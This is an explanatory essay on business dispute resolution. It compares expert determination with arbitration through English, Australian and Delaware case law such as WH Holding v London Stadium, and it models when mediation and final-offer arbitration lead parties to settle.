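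Arbitrators must let each side put its case and answer the other's. If they privately telephoned the kiln's manufacturer and relied on what they heard, a court could annul their award. A chemist acting as an expert could telephone the manufacturer privately. An expert may investigate independently and generally has no duty to show the parties the results, according to *You do the maths* (2026), a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone. This saves time, but B might never get the chance to point out that the manufacturer was describing a different model. A and B can reduce this risk by requiring the chemist to accept written arguments and send both parties a draft for comment.

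An expert can be liable to the parties for negligence, whereas the Arbitration Act protects arbitrators unless they act in bad faith. Many experts ask for similar protection before they accept the work. Hill Dickinson's *Court of Appeal finds no manifest error in expert determination* describes an agreement that excluded the expert's liability for any act or omission. A good chemist may turn down a large dispute without such a term, but a party that agrees to it may have nobody to recover the money from if it loses because of the expert's careless mistake.

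If B ignores the chemist's decision, A cannot rely on the New York Convention, which does not cover experts' decisions. A could instead use the contract's arbitration clause and ask arbitrators to order B to comply. The arbitrators would normally treat the chemist's figure as settled, and A could then enforce their award in most countries. Parties with assets abroad therefore have a good reason to provide for arbitration after expert determination.

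The contract also has to deal with a party that won't cooperate. In *Apache v Neo Energy*, a 2023 case that Haynes Boone describes, the English High Court said that a party could not defeat the process by wrongly refusing to help appoint the expert, and that a court would probably order it to cooperate. Getting that order still takes time and money.

Parties sometimes argue after a decision about whether the person who made it was an expert or an arbitrator, because so much depends on the answer. Many contracts settle this by stating that the person acts "as an expert and not as an arbitrator". In *Jako Industries Pty Ltd v Perkins (WA) Pty Ltd* (2026), a company asked the Supreme Court of Western Australia to declare that a determination had no effect, and the judge had to consider whether the expert had really acted as an arbitrator. Allens' *WA Supreme Court upholds expert determination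 despite parallels with arbitration* (2026) reports that the court upheld the determination even though the process had resembled an arbitration. Parties can therefore give an expert a fairly formal procedure without turning the expert into an arbitrator.

Delaware courts also look at what the contract calls for. In the leading case, *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC* (2018), a merger agreement sent certain disputes to an accounting firm, and the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the agreement called for an expert determination. Clifford Chance (2018) explains that the court therefore had to decide whether the accountants could consider evidence from outside the contract, a question an arbitrator would normally have decided. The court found that the agreement did not allow it. By contrast, Morris James (2019) describes a Delaware contract that used the word "arbitration",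 and the court enforced it as an arbitration clause.

### Which disputes suit an expert?

Haynes Boone's examples of questions suited to expert determination include whether goods meet a specification, how much royalty is due and what a stake in an oil field is worth. Hausfeld's *High Court ruling results in an off-pitch victory for West Ham* also recommends experts for valuation and technical issues, rather than for complex disputes with many issues.

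A dispute suits an expert if it meets four conditions:

- The question is narrow, so that everyone can tell what the expert has to answer.
- Specialists have an accepted method for answering it. Two competent experts would then probably agree, and it matters less which one the parties get.
- The answer depends on specialist knowledge more than on whose witness is telling the truth or what the contract means.
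- The parties need the answer quickly enough to give up most of their rights to challenge it.

The battery plant's disputes do very differently on this test.

| | Kiln | Exclusivity | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the question narrow? | Yes: is the powder above 20 parts per million? | Fairly: does a minority stake count as competing? | No |
| Is there an accepted method? | Yes, laboratory analysis | Yes, but it is legal interpretation | No |
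| What does the answer depend on? | Chemistry | The contract's wording, and perhaps what B's managers intended | Forecasts and how much risk each owner will take |
| Is it urgent? | Yes, the plant may be making powder it cannot sell | Only if B is about to share secrets, and a court can deal with that | Not while last year's budget applies |
| Should an expert decide? | Yes | Probably not | Only a defined part of it |

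A and B could appoint a lawyer as their expert on exclusivity. But if A's case rests on what B planned to do with its stake, A will want to see B's internal emails and cross-examine its managers. An expert can't order either unless the contract gives them that power.

For the budget, the companies could ask a market analyst how likely demand is to hold up. Under the 10% standard described earlier, the new production line is worth building if the probability is above about 58%. One good analyst might estimate 50% and another 65%, so the choice of analyst would determine whether the plant spends $20 million.

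The kiln dispute becomes harder if the chemist's answer depends on what the contract means. Suppose 4 of the 23 parts per million are sodium. Sodium is a metal, so A counts it. B says battery makers use "metal impurities" to mean iron, zinc and other metals that can short-circuit a cell. Without the sodium, the total is 19 parts per million and the powder passes.

This question is about what a contract means, but a chemist who has worked in the industry may know the trade's usage better than a judge. As with the batch and monthly figures, the chemist can report each metal separately and let arbitrators decide what the contract means.

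A and B can't always separate the two questions like this. The limit might apply only "under normal operating conditions", and the amount of impurity might change with the kiln's temperature, its speed and the raw material. The chemist then has to know what "normal" means before taking a sample, because testing every combination would be impractical. A and B should either have arbitrators define the conditions first or state clearly that the chemist may do so. Otherwise, the loser may argue that the chemist had no right to decide.

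### Who decides whether a question is for the expert?

*Barclays v Nylon* is the main English case on this. Alan Burnell, who had worked at Barclays, set up two hedge funds in 2004. Barclays invested £250 million in them and became a partner in Nylon Capital, the firm that managed their investments. Barclays began withdrawing its money in December 2009. The parties then disagreed about whether the profit Barclays had made on its own £250 million had to go into the pool the partners shared.

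The partnership agreement sent disputes about the amount of a profit allocation to an accountant acting as an expert, and all other disputes to the English courts. It let the accountant interpret the agreement and rule on the limits of their own powers, and it made the accountant's decision final. Barclays went to court, and Nylon asked the court to halt the case so that the accountant could decide.

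The Court of Appeal refused to stop it. A court always has the final say on whether an expert has power to decide a dispute, even if the contract says the expert's decision on that is final. The judges also declined to read the expert clause broadly. The *Fiona Trust* presumption in favor of a single tribunal did not apply, because parties who send some questions to an expert and the rest to a court have plainly chosen two decision-makers.

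Under the clause's ordinary wording, a party could go to the accountant only after Burnell had allocated the profits and 30 days had passed. Burnell had allocated nothing, so the accountant had no power yet. Thomas thought this made commercial sense. The partners might well trust an accountant to check an allocation, but they were unlikely to want an accountant, advised by a lawyer, to settle the general meaning of their agreement when a judge was available.

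Courts treat a missing preliminary step more strictly in expert determination than they now do in arbitration. In *C v D*, the arbitrators' decision about the misdirected letter was final, but in *Barclays v Nylon* the court decided that the accountant could not rule on the dispute because the allocation was missing. If A calls for a chemist before its 30 days of negotiation are over, it risks getting a decision that does not bind B.

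The timing of an objection also matters. The judges in *Barclays v Nylon* were willing to rule at the start on whether the accountant had the power to decide the dispute, because an expert without that power would be wasting everyone's time. They distinguished this from a dispute that clearly belongs to the expert, where the parties disagree about how the expert should read the contract. Courts usually wait then, since the expert may read it correctly. If B accepts that the kiln is a matter for the chemist, it will probably have to wait for the report before complaining about sodium.

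Delaware courts tend to leave less to the expert. JD Supra describes cases that confine experts to technical questions in their own field. In *Chicago Bridge v Westinghouse* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court held that an expert adjusting the price of a business after its sale could not consider legal issues. Later, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to make a company called Trimaran submit a question to an accountant because it was outside the accountant's expertise. A Delaware judge might well not let the chemist decide the sodium question unless the contract clearly assigned it to the chemist.

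### When does a wrong answer bind the parties?

Lord Denning gave the basic English rule in 1976. If two people agree to accept a valuer's price, and the valuer acts honestly, they are bound by the price even if the valuer makes a mistake. But fraud cancels the decision, whether or not it changed the result.

In *Jones v Sherwood*, the Court of Appeal added that an expert's determination is not binding if the expert departs from their instructions in a material way, for example by valuing the wrong number of shares or shares in the wrong company. The price under a share purchase agreement depended on the amount of certain sales, which accountants were to determine as experts. According to isurv's *Jones and another v Sherwood Computer Services plc*, the accountants gave a figure without reasons, and a party objected that they had left out some transactions. The court upheld the figure because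 the accountants had done what they were asked to do.

In *Nikko Hotels v MEPC*, a case about a hotel's rent, the judge, Knox, put this as the difference between answering the right question wrongly, which binds the parties, and answering the wrong question, which does not. According to Estates Gazette's *Nikko Hotels (UK) Ltd v MEPC plc*, an accountant had interpreted a formula in the lease with a senior barrister sitting as legal adviser. The tenants thought the interpretation was wrong, but they were bound by it. Giving an expert a legal adviser makes sense for a mixed question, and would suit the sodium problem if A and B wanted a single decider.

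*Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001) shows how strict the rule about instructions can be. The contract was for gasoil, a fuel, with a density of no more than 0.876 kilograms per liter. It named a test method and made an independent inspector's result final except for fraud or manifest error. *Cargo Quality* (2002), by the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual, explains that the inspectors instead used a newer, more accurate method that was usual at the port. They measured 0.8750, so the cargo passed. Both sides agreed that the samples would also have passed under the contract's method.

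The result still did not bind the buyers, because they had agreed to accept the result of one test and the inspectors had performed another. A departure from instructions makes the result non-binding whether or not it changed the answer, unless the departure was too trivial to matter to anyone.

If the court had asked whether the choice of method mattered, the parties would have been back to arguing about the quality of the fuel, which the inspection was meant to settle. That is a reason to reject the result, even though it seems perverse to do so when the test was more accurate than the one named. The drafters could easily have avoided this by allowing "the named method or a more accurate one". If A and B name a laboratory method for the powder, they should add those words, and the chemist should read the contract before choosing an instrument.

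It is less clear whether an expert who misreads the contract has answered the wrong question or has answered the right one wrongly. In *Mercury v Director General of Telecommunications*, a case from the 1990s, Hoffmann argued that parties who tell an expert to apply a principle normally agree to its true meaning, not the expert's reading of it, so an expert who adopts the wrong meaning exceeds the authority the parties gave. By contrast, he said, a deliberately loose standard leaves the expert to judge whether the facts satisfy it.

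Neuberger took up the argument in *Barclays v Nylon* with the example of an accountant who values the right number of shares but sets the price too low, because he misreads the company's rules and assumes that the owner cannot sell them freely. Neuberger doubted that a contract simply asking for a valuation would make the mistaken price binding. He thought it would be odd for an accountant with no legal training to have the final say on a point of law when the Arbitration Act gives parties a limited right to appeal to a court on a point of law decided by an arbitrator.

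Thomas saw merit in this but left the question for another case, and both judges accepted that the contract's wording could change the answer. Neuberger also advised experts to state what the figure would have been on the other reading. If the chemist reports 23 with sodium and 19 without it, A and B know how much the legal point changes the figure, and they may decide it is cheaper to settle than to argue.

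### West Ham and the London Stadium

*WH Holding v London Stadium* tested how far an expert's reading of a formula binds the parties. The stadium, which public money built for the 2012 Olympics, was in the hands of a public body called E20. In 2013 E20 let West Ham United, a football club, play there for 99 years. It also wanted a share of the gain if the club's main shareholders, Sullivan and Gold, later sold at a high price. The contract with WH Holding, the club's owner, calculated E20's payment roughly as follows:

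1. Take the price of the interest sold in a "Qualifying Transaction" and work out what all the shares would be worth at that price.
2. If the answer is more than £125 million, take a percentage of the excess. The percentage rises in bands, from 7.5% to 20%.
3. Reduce the result in proportion to the fraction of the shares sold.

In November 2021 a company controlled by the Czech billionaire Křetínský bought 187 shares from Sullivan and Gold. It also paid Sullivan for an option to buy another 1,022 shares later. It never used the option, which would have cost a further £282 million. The company also bought new shares from WH Holding, but these were not part of the dispute.

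| | Share sale | Option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares covered | 187 | 1,022 |
| Amount paid | £25.8 million | £18 million |
| Amount per share | About £138,000 | About £17,600 |
| Implied value of all 3,438 shares | £475 million | £60.5 million |
| Due to E20 if these are two transactions | £2.5 million | Nothing, because £60.5 million is below the threshold |
| Due to E20 if they are one transaction | £2.5 million | £3.6 million |

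E20 treated the sale and the option as one transaction and added the two implied values, for a total of £535.5 million. This increased the payment in the formula's second step from £46.5 million to £58.5 million. The option covered 29.7% of the shares, and 29.7% of the extra £12 million is about £3.6 million.

WH Holding objected that £475 million and £60.5 million were two estimates of the value of the same club, so adding them made no sense. The contract's definition of the price had one paragraph for a sale of some of the shares and another for an option, joined by "or". WH Holding said this made the two paragraphs alternatives.

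The parties chose a senior barrister, Terence Mowschenson, as their expert, presumably because the question was mainly legal. In February 2023 he agreed with E20. The contract defined a Qualifying Transaction as "any sale or transfer of any interest in the Club" and expressly included options, so a single deal could contain both a sale and an option. Mowschenson applied the matching paragraph to each part and added the results, which came to £6,132,541.65, according to Solicitors Journal's *WH Holding Limited v London Stadium LLP*.

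The contract made the expert's decision final "in the absence of manifest error". WH Holding went to the High Court, where Paul Mitchell, another senior barrister sitting as a judge, found two such errors in January 2025. Mowschenson had combined two calculations that the contract treated as alternatives, in effect reading "or" as "and", and had treated two transactions as one. Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v E20 Stadium LLP* adds that, in the judge's view, even a single transaction would not have helped E20, because the contract had no method for calculating one payment from both parts. Mitchell thought the expert had no difficult judgment to make and only needed to apply the words and do "the mathematics" (quoted by Mondaq).

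In February 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed this. Phillips gave the main judgment and stated the test for a manifest error. The mistake must be so obvious, after an investigation limited in time and extent, that it would "admit of no difference of opinion", and it must also be obviously capable of affecting the determination. Parties can agree on a different test, but these parties had not. RPC's *Manifest error in expert determinations* traces the wording to *Veba* and later cases, including a 2023 decision of the UK Supreme Court.

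Both sides accepted this test and tried to refine it. E20 argued that a limited investigation meant one without argument from both sides' lawyers. *Court Of Appeal Finds Expert's Determination Was Not Manifestly In Error* (McIntosh, 2026) explains that E20 borrowed the idea from applications for permission to appeal against arbitrators' decisions, which judges usually decide on paper. The court rejected E20's argument because a party challenges an expert's decision through an ordinary claim, or as a defence when the other side tries to enforce it, and either leads to a hearing.

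E20 also said that a judge should not first decide whether the expert was wrong and then ask whether the error was obvious. A judge who has just found a mistake is more likely to think it obvious. This concern has some merit, and it may be what happened to Mitchell, but the court saw nothing wrong with the two stages. It is hard to see how a judge could decide whether an error was obvious without considering whether it was an error.

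WH Holding's refinement was that people who agree on a formula expect the expert to apply it correctly, so a wrong answer should not bind them unless the formula is truly ambiguous. Phillips replied that the parties had asked the expert to settle their dispute about the formula, not to guarantee the right answer. Nobody claimed that Mowschenson had departed from these instructions. A special rule would also have required judges to decide which contract terms were formulas, which would have created new disputes.

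Phillips thought Mowschenson's reading was arguable. The definition of a transaction was wide enough to cover the whole deal, and the word "or" could separate the rules for different parts of one transaction without forcing a choice between them. Ashurst's *Manifest Error in Expert Determination* notes that the expert could also consider the clause's purpose, which was arguably to count all the money the main shareholders received above the threshold. The contract did not explain how to add the parts, but the same gap would appear if someone sold shares in several batches at different prices.

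Phillips acknowledged that he might have agreed with WH Holding if the court had been deciding what the contract meant. But the court was deciding only whether Mowschenson's answer was obviously wrong, and because it was not, WH Holding had to accept it.

This seems right on the contract's wording. Littleton Chambers' *New Court of Appeal decision* (2026) points out that the expert and the first judge were both leading commercial barristers. When two such people study the same clause and disagree, it is difficult to call one answer unarguable. Disagreement alone cannot rule out a manifest mistake, though, or a distinguished expert could never make one.

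WH Holding's point about adding two values of one club is still strong, and a clearer clause would have settled it. The parties could have worked through an example with an option in 2013 and attached the arithmetic to the contract.

### Which errors are manifest?

If the chemist's table shows 23 parts per million in every batch and the conclusion states that the powder is below the limit of 20, the error is manifest because anyone can see it from the report. If the chemist discards a sample as contaminated and B's chemist would have kept it, the decision may be wrong, but the error is not manifest because competent people could disagree about it.

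Australian courts take a similar approach. McCullough Robertson's *"Manifest error" and expert determinations* describes *Expert Group v TransAction* (2025), in which an accountant had calculated the amount payable under a share sale agreement. The losing side alleged five errors, and the New South Wales Supreme Court found that none was manifest. One alleged error concerned the meaning of a clause. The accountant, who was not a lawyer, had not necessarily chosen the best reading, but the court let it stand because it was arguable.

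Courts applying this test do not uphold everything an expert decides. In *Funtastic v Madman* (2016), also about accounting items in a share sale, a court in Victoria found that the expert had made a manifest error in interpreting the agreement and so had treated one item wrongly. The court left another item alone because it involved professional judgment. The matter went back to the expert, which is usually the cheapest remedy if the parties still trust the person they chose.

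Parties who want more protection against legal mistakes can write it into the contract. The barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025) reports that in *GSY v Gladstone*, an English case from December 2025, the contract made the expert's decision binding except for manifest error "or in relation to questions of law". Without a full trial, the court declared that part of the decision was not binding. If WH Holding and E20 had included an exception for questions of law, the Court of Appeal would probably have had to decide what "or" meant.

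### How much finality should the parties buy?

If a contract makes the expert's decision final and has no exception for manifest error, an English court will generally intervene only for fraud, bias or a material departure from instructions. Adding the exception protects the parties from an absurd result, but it also gives the loser a ground for challenging the decision. West Ham's owner and E20 spent three years arguing over £3.6 million after their expert had decided. Haynes Boone suggests that arbitration under a major institution's rules would have ended the dispute sooner, because those awards have no exception for manifest error. That is plausible for a dispute that was legal from the start, but much less likely for the powder, which a laboratory can test in days.

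An expert's mistake about a payment usually moves money from one party to the other. Over a long contract with dozens of small technical disputes, A and B can each expect to gain from some mistakes and lose from others, so a quick final answer is worth more to them than a perfect one. In a single dispute over $100 million, there are no other disputes to offset a mistake, and it could ruin the company that suffers it. The larger the sum compared with the parties' other business together, the more it is worth paying for a hearing, disclosure of documents and some right of review.

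However, Ashurst sees experts increasingly deciding complex, high-value disputes, although the firm questions whether they are always appropriate. Mondaq warns of "rough justice" that a party cannot appeal. Expert determination may also save less when the stakes are high, because a party that loses a large sum has more reason to search at length for ways the expert departed from instructions. CMS Law-Now's *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999) describes two oil companies that let an expert reset their shares of a North Sea field's costs and output. Enterprise Oil challenged the result, arguing that the expert had not used the software the contract required to map the seabed.

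Expert determination can suit a dispute even when a lot of money is at stake. The size of an oil reservoir is a question for geologists however much the oil is worth, and arbitrators would have to learn the geology from expert witnesses paid by the parties. A panel of three experts, or a right to a second determination in disputes above a certain sum, would reduce the risk of one person's mistake while keeping the decision with people who understand the subject.

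For the battery plant, A and B could agree to this clause: "The chemist shall report each metal separately, using the named method or a more accurate one. The decision is final except for fraud or manifest error. A party that alleges a manifest error must first ask the chemist to correct it, within 14 days of the report. The parties shall comply with the decision unless the chemist or a tribunal changes it. If complying would cost more than $5 million, either party may instead refer the dispute to arbitration within the same 14 days."

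If the kiln repair costs $2 million, B has until 12 July 2027 to point out a slip in the report. B can still argue about sodium before arbitrators if the contract leaves the meaning of "metal impurities" to them, but it has to start repairing the kiln in the meantime.

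## Do the early steps produce settlements, and how does the last step affect bargaining?

Court judgments make the early steps look ineffective, because a dispute that settles in mediation produces no judgment. But the 461 mediators who answered CEDR's survey reported that 70% of their cases settled on the day and another 17% soon afterwards. The combined rate of 87% is typical. It was 86% in 2014, according to Wolters Kluwer's *CEDR's Sixth Mediation Audit 2014*, and 93% in 2021, according to CMS's *CEDR Mediation Audit 2021*.

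These are the mediators' own accounts, and nobody checks them against case files. Courts that run mediation programs can count the results themselves. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reports that its program settled 68% of cases in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The court handles different disputes from a London mediator, so its figures don't show that British mediators exaggerate. The 16-point fall in one year suggests that the settlement rate depends heavily on which cases come in.

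It is harder to know how many of these disputes would have settled without a mediator. People who agree to mediate are often ready to make a deal, and many who never mediate also settle. In the ICC figures for 2025 given earlier, about 44% of arbitrations ended in a withdrawal instead of an award. If all those withdrawals were settlements, and the same share of CEDR's cases would have settled without mediation, then mediation produced only about half of the 87%.

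CEDR estimates that commercial mediation saves British business around £8 billion a year, but this assumes the cases would otherwise have gone through litigation. The survey also doesn't separate mediations required by a contract from those the parties chose once a dispute had begun. A proper test would randomly assign some disputes to mediation and compare them with similar disputes not assigned to it.

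### Boards and adjudicators

The *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* from King's College London (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024) is the best recent source on dispute boards. It collected answers from 213 people and organizations about projects between 2018 and 2023. When asked how often a board's decision went on to arbitration or court, 67% of the individuals and 72% of the companies and other commercial bodies chose the lowest band, 0% to 10% of the time. When a case did go further, 79% of the individuals said the later decision was never or only rarely substantially different from the board's.

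These percentages are shares of respondents rather than disputes, so a respondent who had seen two decisions counts as much as one who had seen fifty. Several respondents may also have reported on the same board, which the researchers could not detect because the answers were anonymous.

Among the individuals, who included board members and lawyers, 70% said that parties obeyed binding decisions always or most of the time, compared with 52% of the companies, although only 23 companies answered. Earlier research relied even more on people likely to favour the boards. Fenwick Elliott's *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* describes a survey of 63 people who had attended the 2001 annual meeting of DRBF, the foundation that promotes the boards.

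British construction law provides a larger body of cases. Since 1998, either party to most construction contracts has had the right to send a dispute to an adjudicator, whose decision binds both sides until a court or tribunal decides otherwise. Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, counted 2,264 referrals in the year to April 2024, the most on record. They also surveyed 166 people who work in the field. Nearly half said that a case typically took 29 to 42 days. 52% said that no adjudicated dispute had gone on to court or arbitration that year, and another 18% said that fewer than 5% had.

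The count of referrals comes from the bodies that appoint adjudicators, so it is more reliable than the rest of the data. But Lal (2024) notes that a fifth of the referrals were low-value or fast-track cases, and that it is unclear how many ended in a decision. The researchers recruited many of their respondents through professional networks and the Adjudication Society, which promotes adjudication.

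A loser may also stop contesting a decision for reasons unrelated to its quality. The most common type of claim was what builders call a "smash and grab", in which a contractor demands the full sum it billed because the customer missed the deadline for disputing the bill. The customer may still think the work was worth less but decide that the difference does not justify a lawsuit.

### When can two parties settle?

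Suppose A claims $10 million in damages from B for breaking the exclusivity promise, and an arbitration would cost each company $1 million. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. It expects $7 million on average, or $6 million after its costs, and will turn down anything less. B puts A's chance at 40%. It expects to pay $4 million on average, plus $1 million in costs, so it will offer at most $5 million, which is $1 million less than A will accept.

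In general, let S be the stake, pA and pB each side's estimate of A's chance of winning, and cA and cB their costs. A will accept no less than pA × S − cA, and B will pay no more than pB × S + cB. They can settle if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum:

pA × S − cA ≤ pB × S + cB

Moving the terms around gives:

(pA − pB) × S ≤ cA + cB

The left side is the dollar value of the two companies' disagreement about A's chances. The right side is what they save together by not arbitrating. Here the disagreement is worth $3 million, more than the $2 million saving.

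Now suppose that a mediator, or an independent expert's opinion, makes each company a little less confident.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's estimate of its chance of winning | 70% | 65% |
| B's estimate of A's chance | 40% | 50% |
| The least A will accept | $6 million | $5.5 million |
| The most B will pay | $5 million | $6 million |
| Disagreement, in money | $3 million | $1.5 million |
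| Combined costs of arbitration | $2 million | $2 million |
| Can they settle? | No | Yes, for $5.5 million to $6 million |

A and B still disagree by 15 percentage points about their chances of winning. The mediator only had to narrow their disagreement enough for the costs saved by settling to cover the remaining difference.

The calculation assumes that each side pays its own costs. In England, arbitrators usually order the loser to pay most of the winner's costs. This makes settlement harder when both parties are optimistic, because each expects the other to pay. If the loser paid all the costs of both sides, A would want at least $5.8 million after the mediation, and B would still pay up to $6 million. They could settle, but the range of amounts acceptable to both would shrink from $500,000 to $200,000.

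Timing also matters, because a settlement saves only the costs that haven't yet been spent. At the outset, A and B can settle if their estimates are within 20 points of each other. If each has spent $800,000 by the eve of the hearing, settling would save only $400,000 between them, and their estimates must be within 4 points. By then the companies have seen each other's evidence, which may have brought their estimates that close.

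The condition helps explain why adjudicators' and boards' decisions often end disputes that either side could reopen. A decision from someone who knows the project gives both parties the same strong evidence about what a tribunal would do, without changing the cost of going to that tribunal.

The parties can fail to agree on a payment that would suit them both because one of them knows something the other doesn't. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) recreates this problem in a laboratory game. One player has a claim and knows whether it is strong or weak. The other has to pay and knows only that one claim in three is strong. An arbitrator awards an average of $3.75 for a strong claim and $1.75 for a weak one, and arbitration costs each player 75 cents.

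The payer can offer $3.00, which every claimant should accept, or $1.00, which only a claimant with a weak claim should accept. The $1.00 offer fails a third of the time, and the payer then pays $4.50 on average, including arbitration costs. Counting the times it succeeds, the offer's average cost is about $2.17. A sensible payer therefore offers $1.00, and a third of the cases go to arbitration, although the players in those cases would have been better off settling.

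An early step helps here if the claimant can prove that its claim is strong. For example, A might show a mediator an internal email from the rival company that A doesn't want to give B yet. If A's claim is weak, A has good reason to be vague, and a mediator can't order A to produce documents.

### How often must mediation succeed?

Suppose mediation costs A and B $100,000 per case, including lawyers' fees, and saves them $2 million whenever it settles a case that would otherwise have gone all the way through arbitration. Leaving delay aside, mediation saves more than it costs if it settles more than 5% of such cases, since 5% of $2 million is $100,000.

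This threshold is low, but the 5% refers only to cases that would otherwise be arbitrated. If 100 pairs of companies mediate and 60 would have settled soon afterwards anyway, the mediations must prevent five arbitrations to recover their $10 million cost. That is 12.5% of the 40 disputes that would otherwise have gone to an award. Given the settlement rates that mediators and courts report, mediation probably meets the threshold in large disputes, even after a generous allowance for self-selection.

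Mediation is harder to justify for small disputes. If an arbitration would cost $200,000 in total and a mediation $50,000, mediation has to prevent one arbitration in four to pay for itself. A and B could reasonably require mediation only for claims above a certain sum and rely on the chief executives' meeting for the rest.

### How an arbitrator at the end changes the talks

The parties bargain with the last step in mind. In the budget dispute there is no last step, so B has little reason to agree to much more than last year's $42 million. If the contract sent the budget to an arbitrator whom both companies expected to choose about $50 million, B would have to take an offer near $50 million seriously. Adding a decider can therefore change the terms of a settlement even if the parties never use one.

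Arbitration can also discourage the parties from settling, which labor economists call the chilling effect. Suppose A and B expect the arbitrator to split the difference between their last positions. If A asks for $60 million and B for $40 million, the midpoint is $50 million. If A comes down to $54 million in the talks and they fail, the midpoint falls to $47 million, so A's concession has cost it $3 million of the budget it wanted. Each side therefore does better to keep an extreme position and hold back its concessions.

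The narcotic effect is a growing dependence on the arbitrator. Negotiators who have used arbitration once may find it easier to use again, partly because they can blame the arbitrator for a result their own side dislikes.

The chilling effect depends on the arbitrator learning what each side offered. Confidentiality rules like SIMC's protect commercial parties from this, since the tribunal would never learn that A offered $54 million in mediation. The effect should also be weaker in disputes about rights, because an arbitrator deciding whether B's minority stake counts as competing has no obvious midpoint to choose.

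### Police and firefighters in New York

Most of the evidence comes from interest arbitration for public employees. New York's Taylor Law of 1967 banned strikes and provided mediation and then factfinding, in which a neutral third party recommends terms. In 1974 the state added compulsory arbitration for police and firefighters, with arbitrators free to set any terms they thought right.

*The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) compared the first three years of this system with 1995 to 2007. An impasse here means the two sides had called on the state's procedure, which begins with a mediator.

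| | 1974–1976 | 1995–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefighter negotiations that reached an impasse | 57% | 28% |
| Police negotiations that reached an impasse | 74% | 40% |
| Firefighter contracts set by an arbitration award | 26% | 7% |
| Police contracts set by an arbitration award | 31% | 9% |

The early evidence gave the critics some support. The probability of an impasse rose by 16% when arbitration was introduced, though the probability of settling in mediation rose by a similar amount. Over the longer run, reliance on arbitration fell sharply. On these rates, awards ended nearly half of the impasses in the first period and about a quarter in the second.

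Arbitrators also gave neither side much reason to prefer an award to a settlement. Police pay rose by between 3.3% and 3.6% a year, whether the parties negotiated the increase or an arbitrator set it. In New Jersey, negotiated raises for police and firefighters averaged 3.70% between 1993 and 2007, and arbitrated raises averaged 3.63%. Arbitrators tend to reproduce the going rate because they weigh pay in comparable cities. A union or city that can predict the award might as well agree to it and save the cost of the hearing.

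The panels' design may have helped. Each side appoints one of the three arbitrators, and the neutral chair often keeps mediating between the other two after the hearing, before anyone writes an award.

Kochan and colleagues could not show that arbitration itself caused the decline. The state collected no systematic data on impasses between 1976 and 1995, and a flood destroyed the records that did exist. Nobody recorded how many contracts came up for negotiation each year, so the researchers had to estimate the number for the later period. New York law also changed in 1982, when a statute began requiring public employers to keep an expired contract in force until there is a new one, which makes a deadlock less urgent for the union.

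A few cities did come to depend on arbitrators. Buffalo and its police and firefighters have needed an arbitrator's award in nearly every negotiation since 1995. These cities tended to be short of money. A mayor who cannot afford a raise, or a union leader who cannot persuade members to accept a pay freeze, may prefer to have an arbitrator impose the terms.

Buffalo also illustrates a problem in measuring the narcotic effect. A city with bad finances will keep returning to the procedure even if using it once has no effect on the next negotiation. Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider found in 1978 that the share of New York police and firefighter negotiations reaching an impasse rose over five rounds of bargaining, from 41% to 47%, 59%, 61% and 65%. That looks like a growing habit, but the units also differed in how often they reached an impasse. Buffalo did every time, while 15% of the police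 units and 8% of the firefighter units never did.

Butler and Ehrenberg (1981), in *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures*, reanalyzed the data with a method that allowed for lasting differences of this kind between cities. They found a narcotic effect in the early rounds and the reverse in the later ones, when units that had used the procedure became less likely to use it again. Kochan and Baderschneider replied that the method threw away information about cities that always or never reached an impasse. They agreed about the early rounds, but thought that by the fourth and fifth rounds impasses had become more common everywhere, including among units new to the procedure.

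Both sides therefore found some early dependence, but the later New York figures suggest that it doesn't have to last. How far this applies to companies is uncertain, because A and B can dissolve their joint venture, while a city and its police have to keep bargaining.

### Does final-offer arbitration help?

In 1966 Carl Stevens proposed countering the chilling effect by requiring the arbitrator to adopt one side's final offer unchanged. The arbitrator then can't split the difference, and an extreme offer is likely to lose. Stevens expected each side to try to look more reasonable than the other, until their offers came so close that they settled without an arbitrator. Major league baseball has used the method for salaries since the 1970s, and a US federal law has applied it to some medical bills since 2022.

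Henry Farber worked out in 1980 how far the offers should move. In his model, the arbitrator has a preferred figure and picks whichever offer is closer to it. The parties don't know the figure, but they know how likely each possibility is. Suppose A and B think the arbitrator's preferred budget is equally likely to be anywhere from $44 million to $56 million, and B offers $44 million. The table compares three offers A could make.

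| A's final offer | Chance that the arbitrator picks it | Average budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60 million | 33% | $49.3 million |
| $56 million | 50% | $50 million |
| $52 million | 67% | $49.3 million |

A's best offer is $56 million. A higher offer would lose too often, and a lower one would give up more money than the better odds of winning are worth. By the same reasoning, B's best reply is $44 million. These offers are closer together than $60 million and $40 million, as Stevens expected, but they are still $12 million apart. With these odds, the gap equals the range of figures the arbitrator might favor, so a contract that makes the arbitrator more predictable should bring the offers closer. If the standard in the contract narrowed the range to $48 million to $52 million, the offers would be $4 million apart.

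Final-offer arbitration might still encourage settlement by making arbitration riskier. An arbitrator who could choose any figure would pick something between $44 million and $56 million, often near the middle. Under final offers, the arbitrator must pick one of those two figures. The average is $50 million either way, but a cautious company should be willing to concede more in a settlement to avoid the added risk.

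Experiments have mostly contradicted this prediction. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) had people bargain in a laboratory under different rules. They drew the arbitrator's preferred awards from a fixed distribution so that differences between human arbitrators could not distort the comparison. Disputes became rarer when they cost more, as the bargaining condition predicts. They also became rarer in ordinary arbitration when the award was harder to predict, which suggests that the players disliked risk. But disputes were at least as common under final offers as under ordinary arbitration. Dorobiala and colleagues report that in the version of the experiment published in 1992, the dispute rate was 10 percentage points higher under final offers. Later experiments by other researchers found gaps of 5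 to 12 points.

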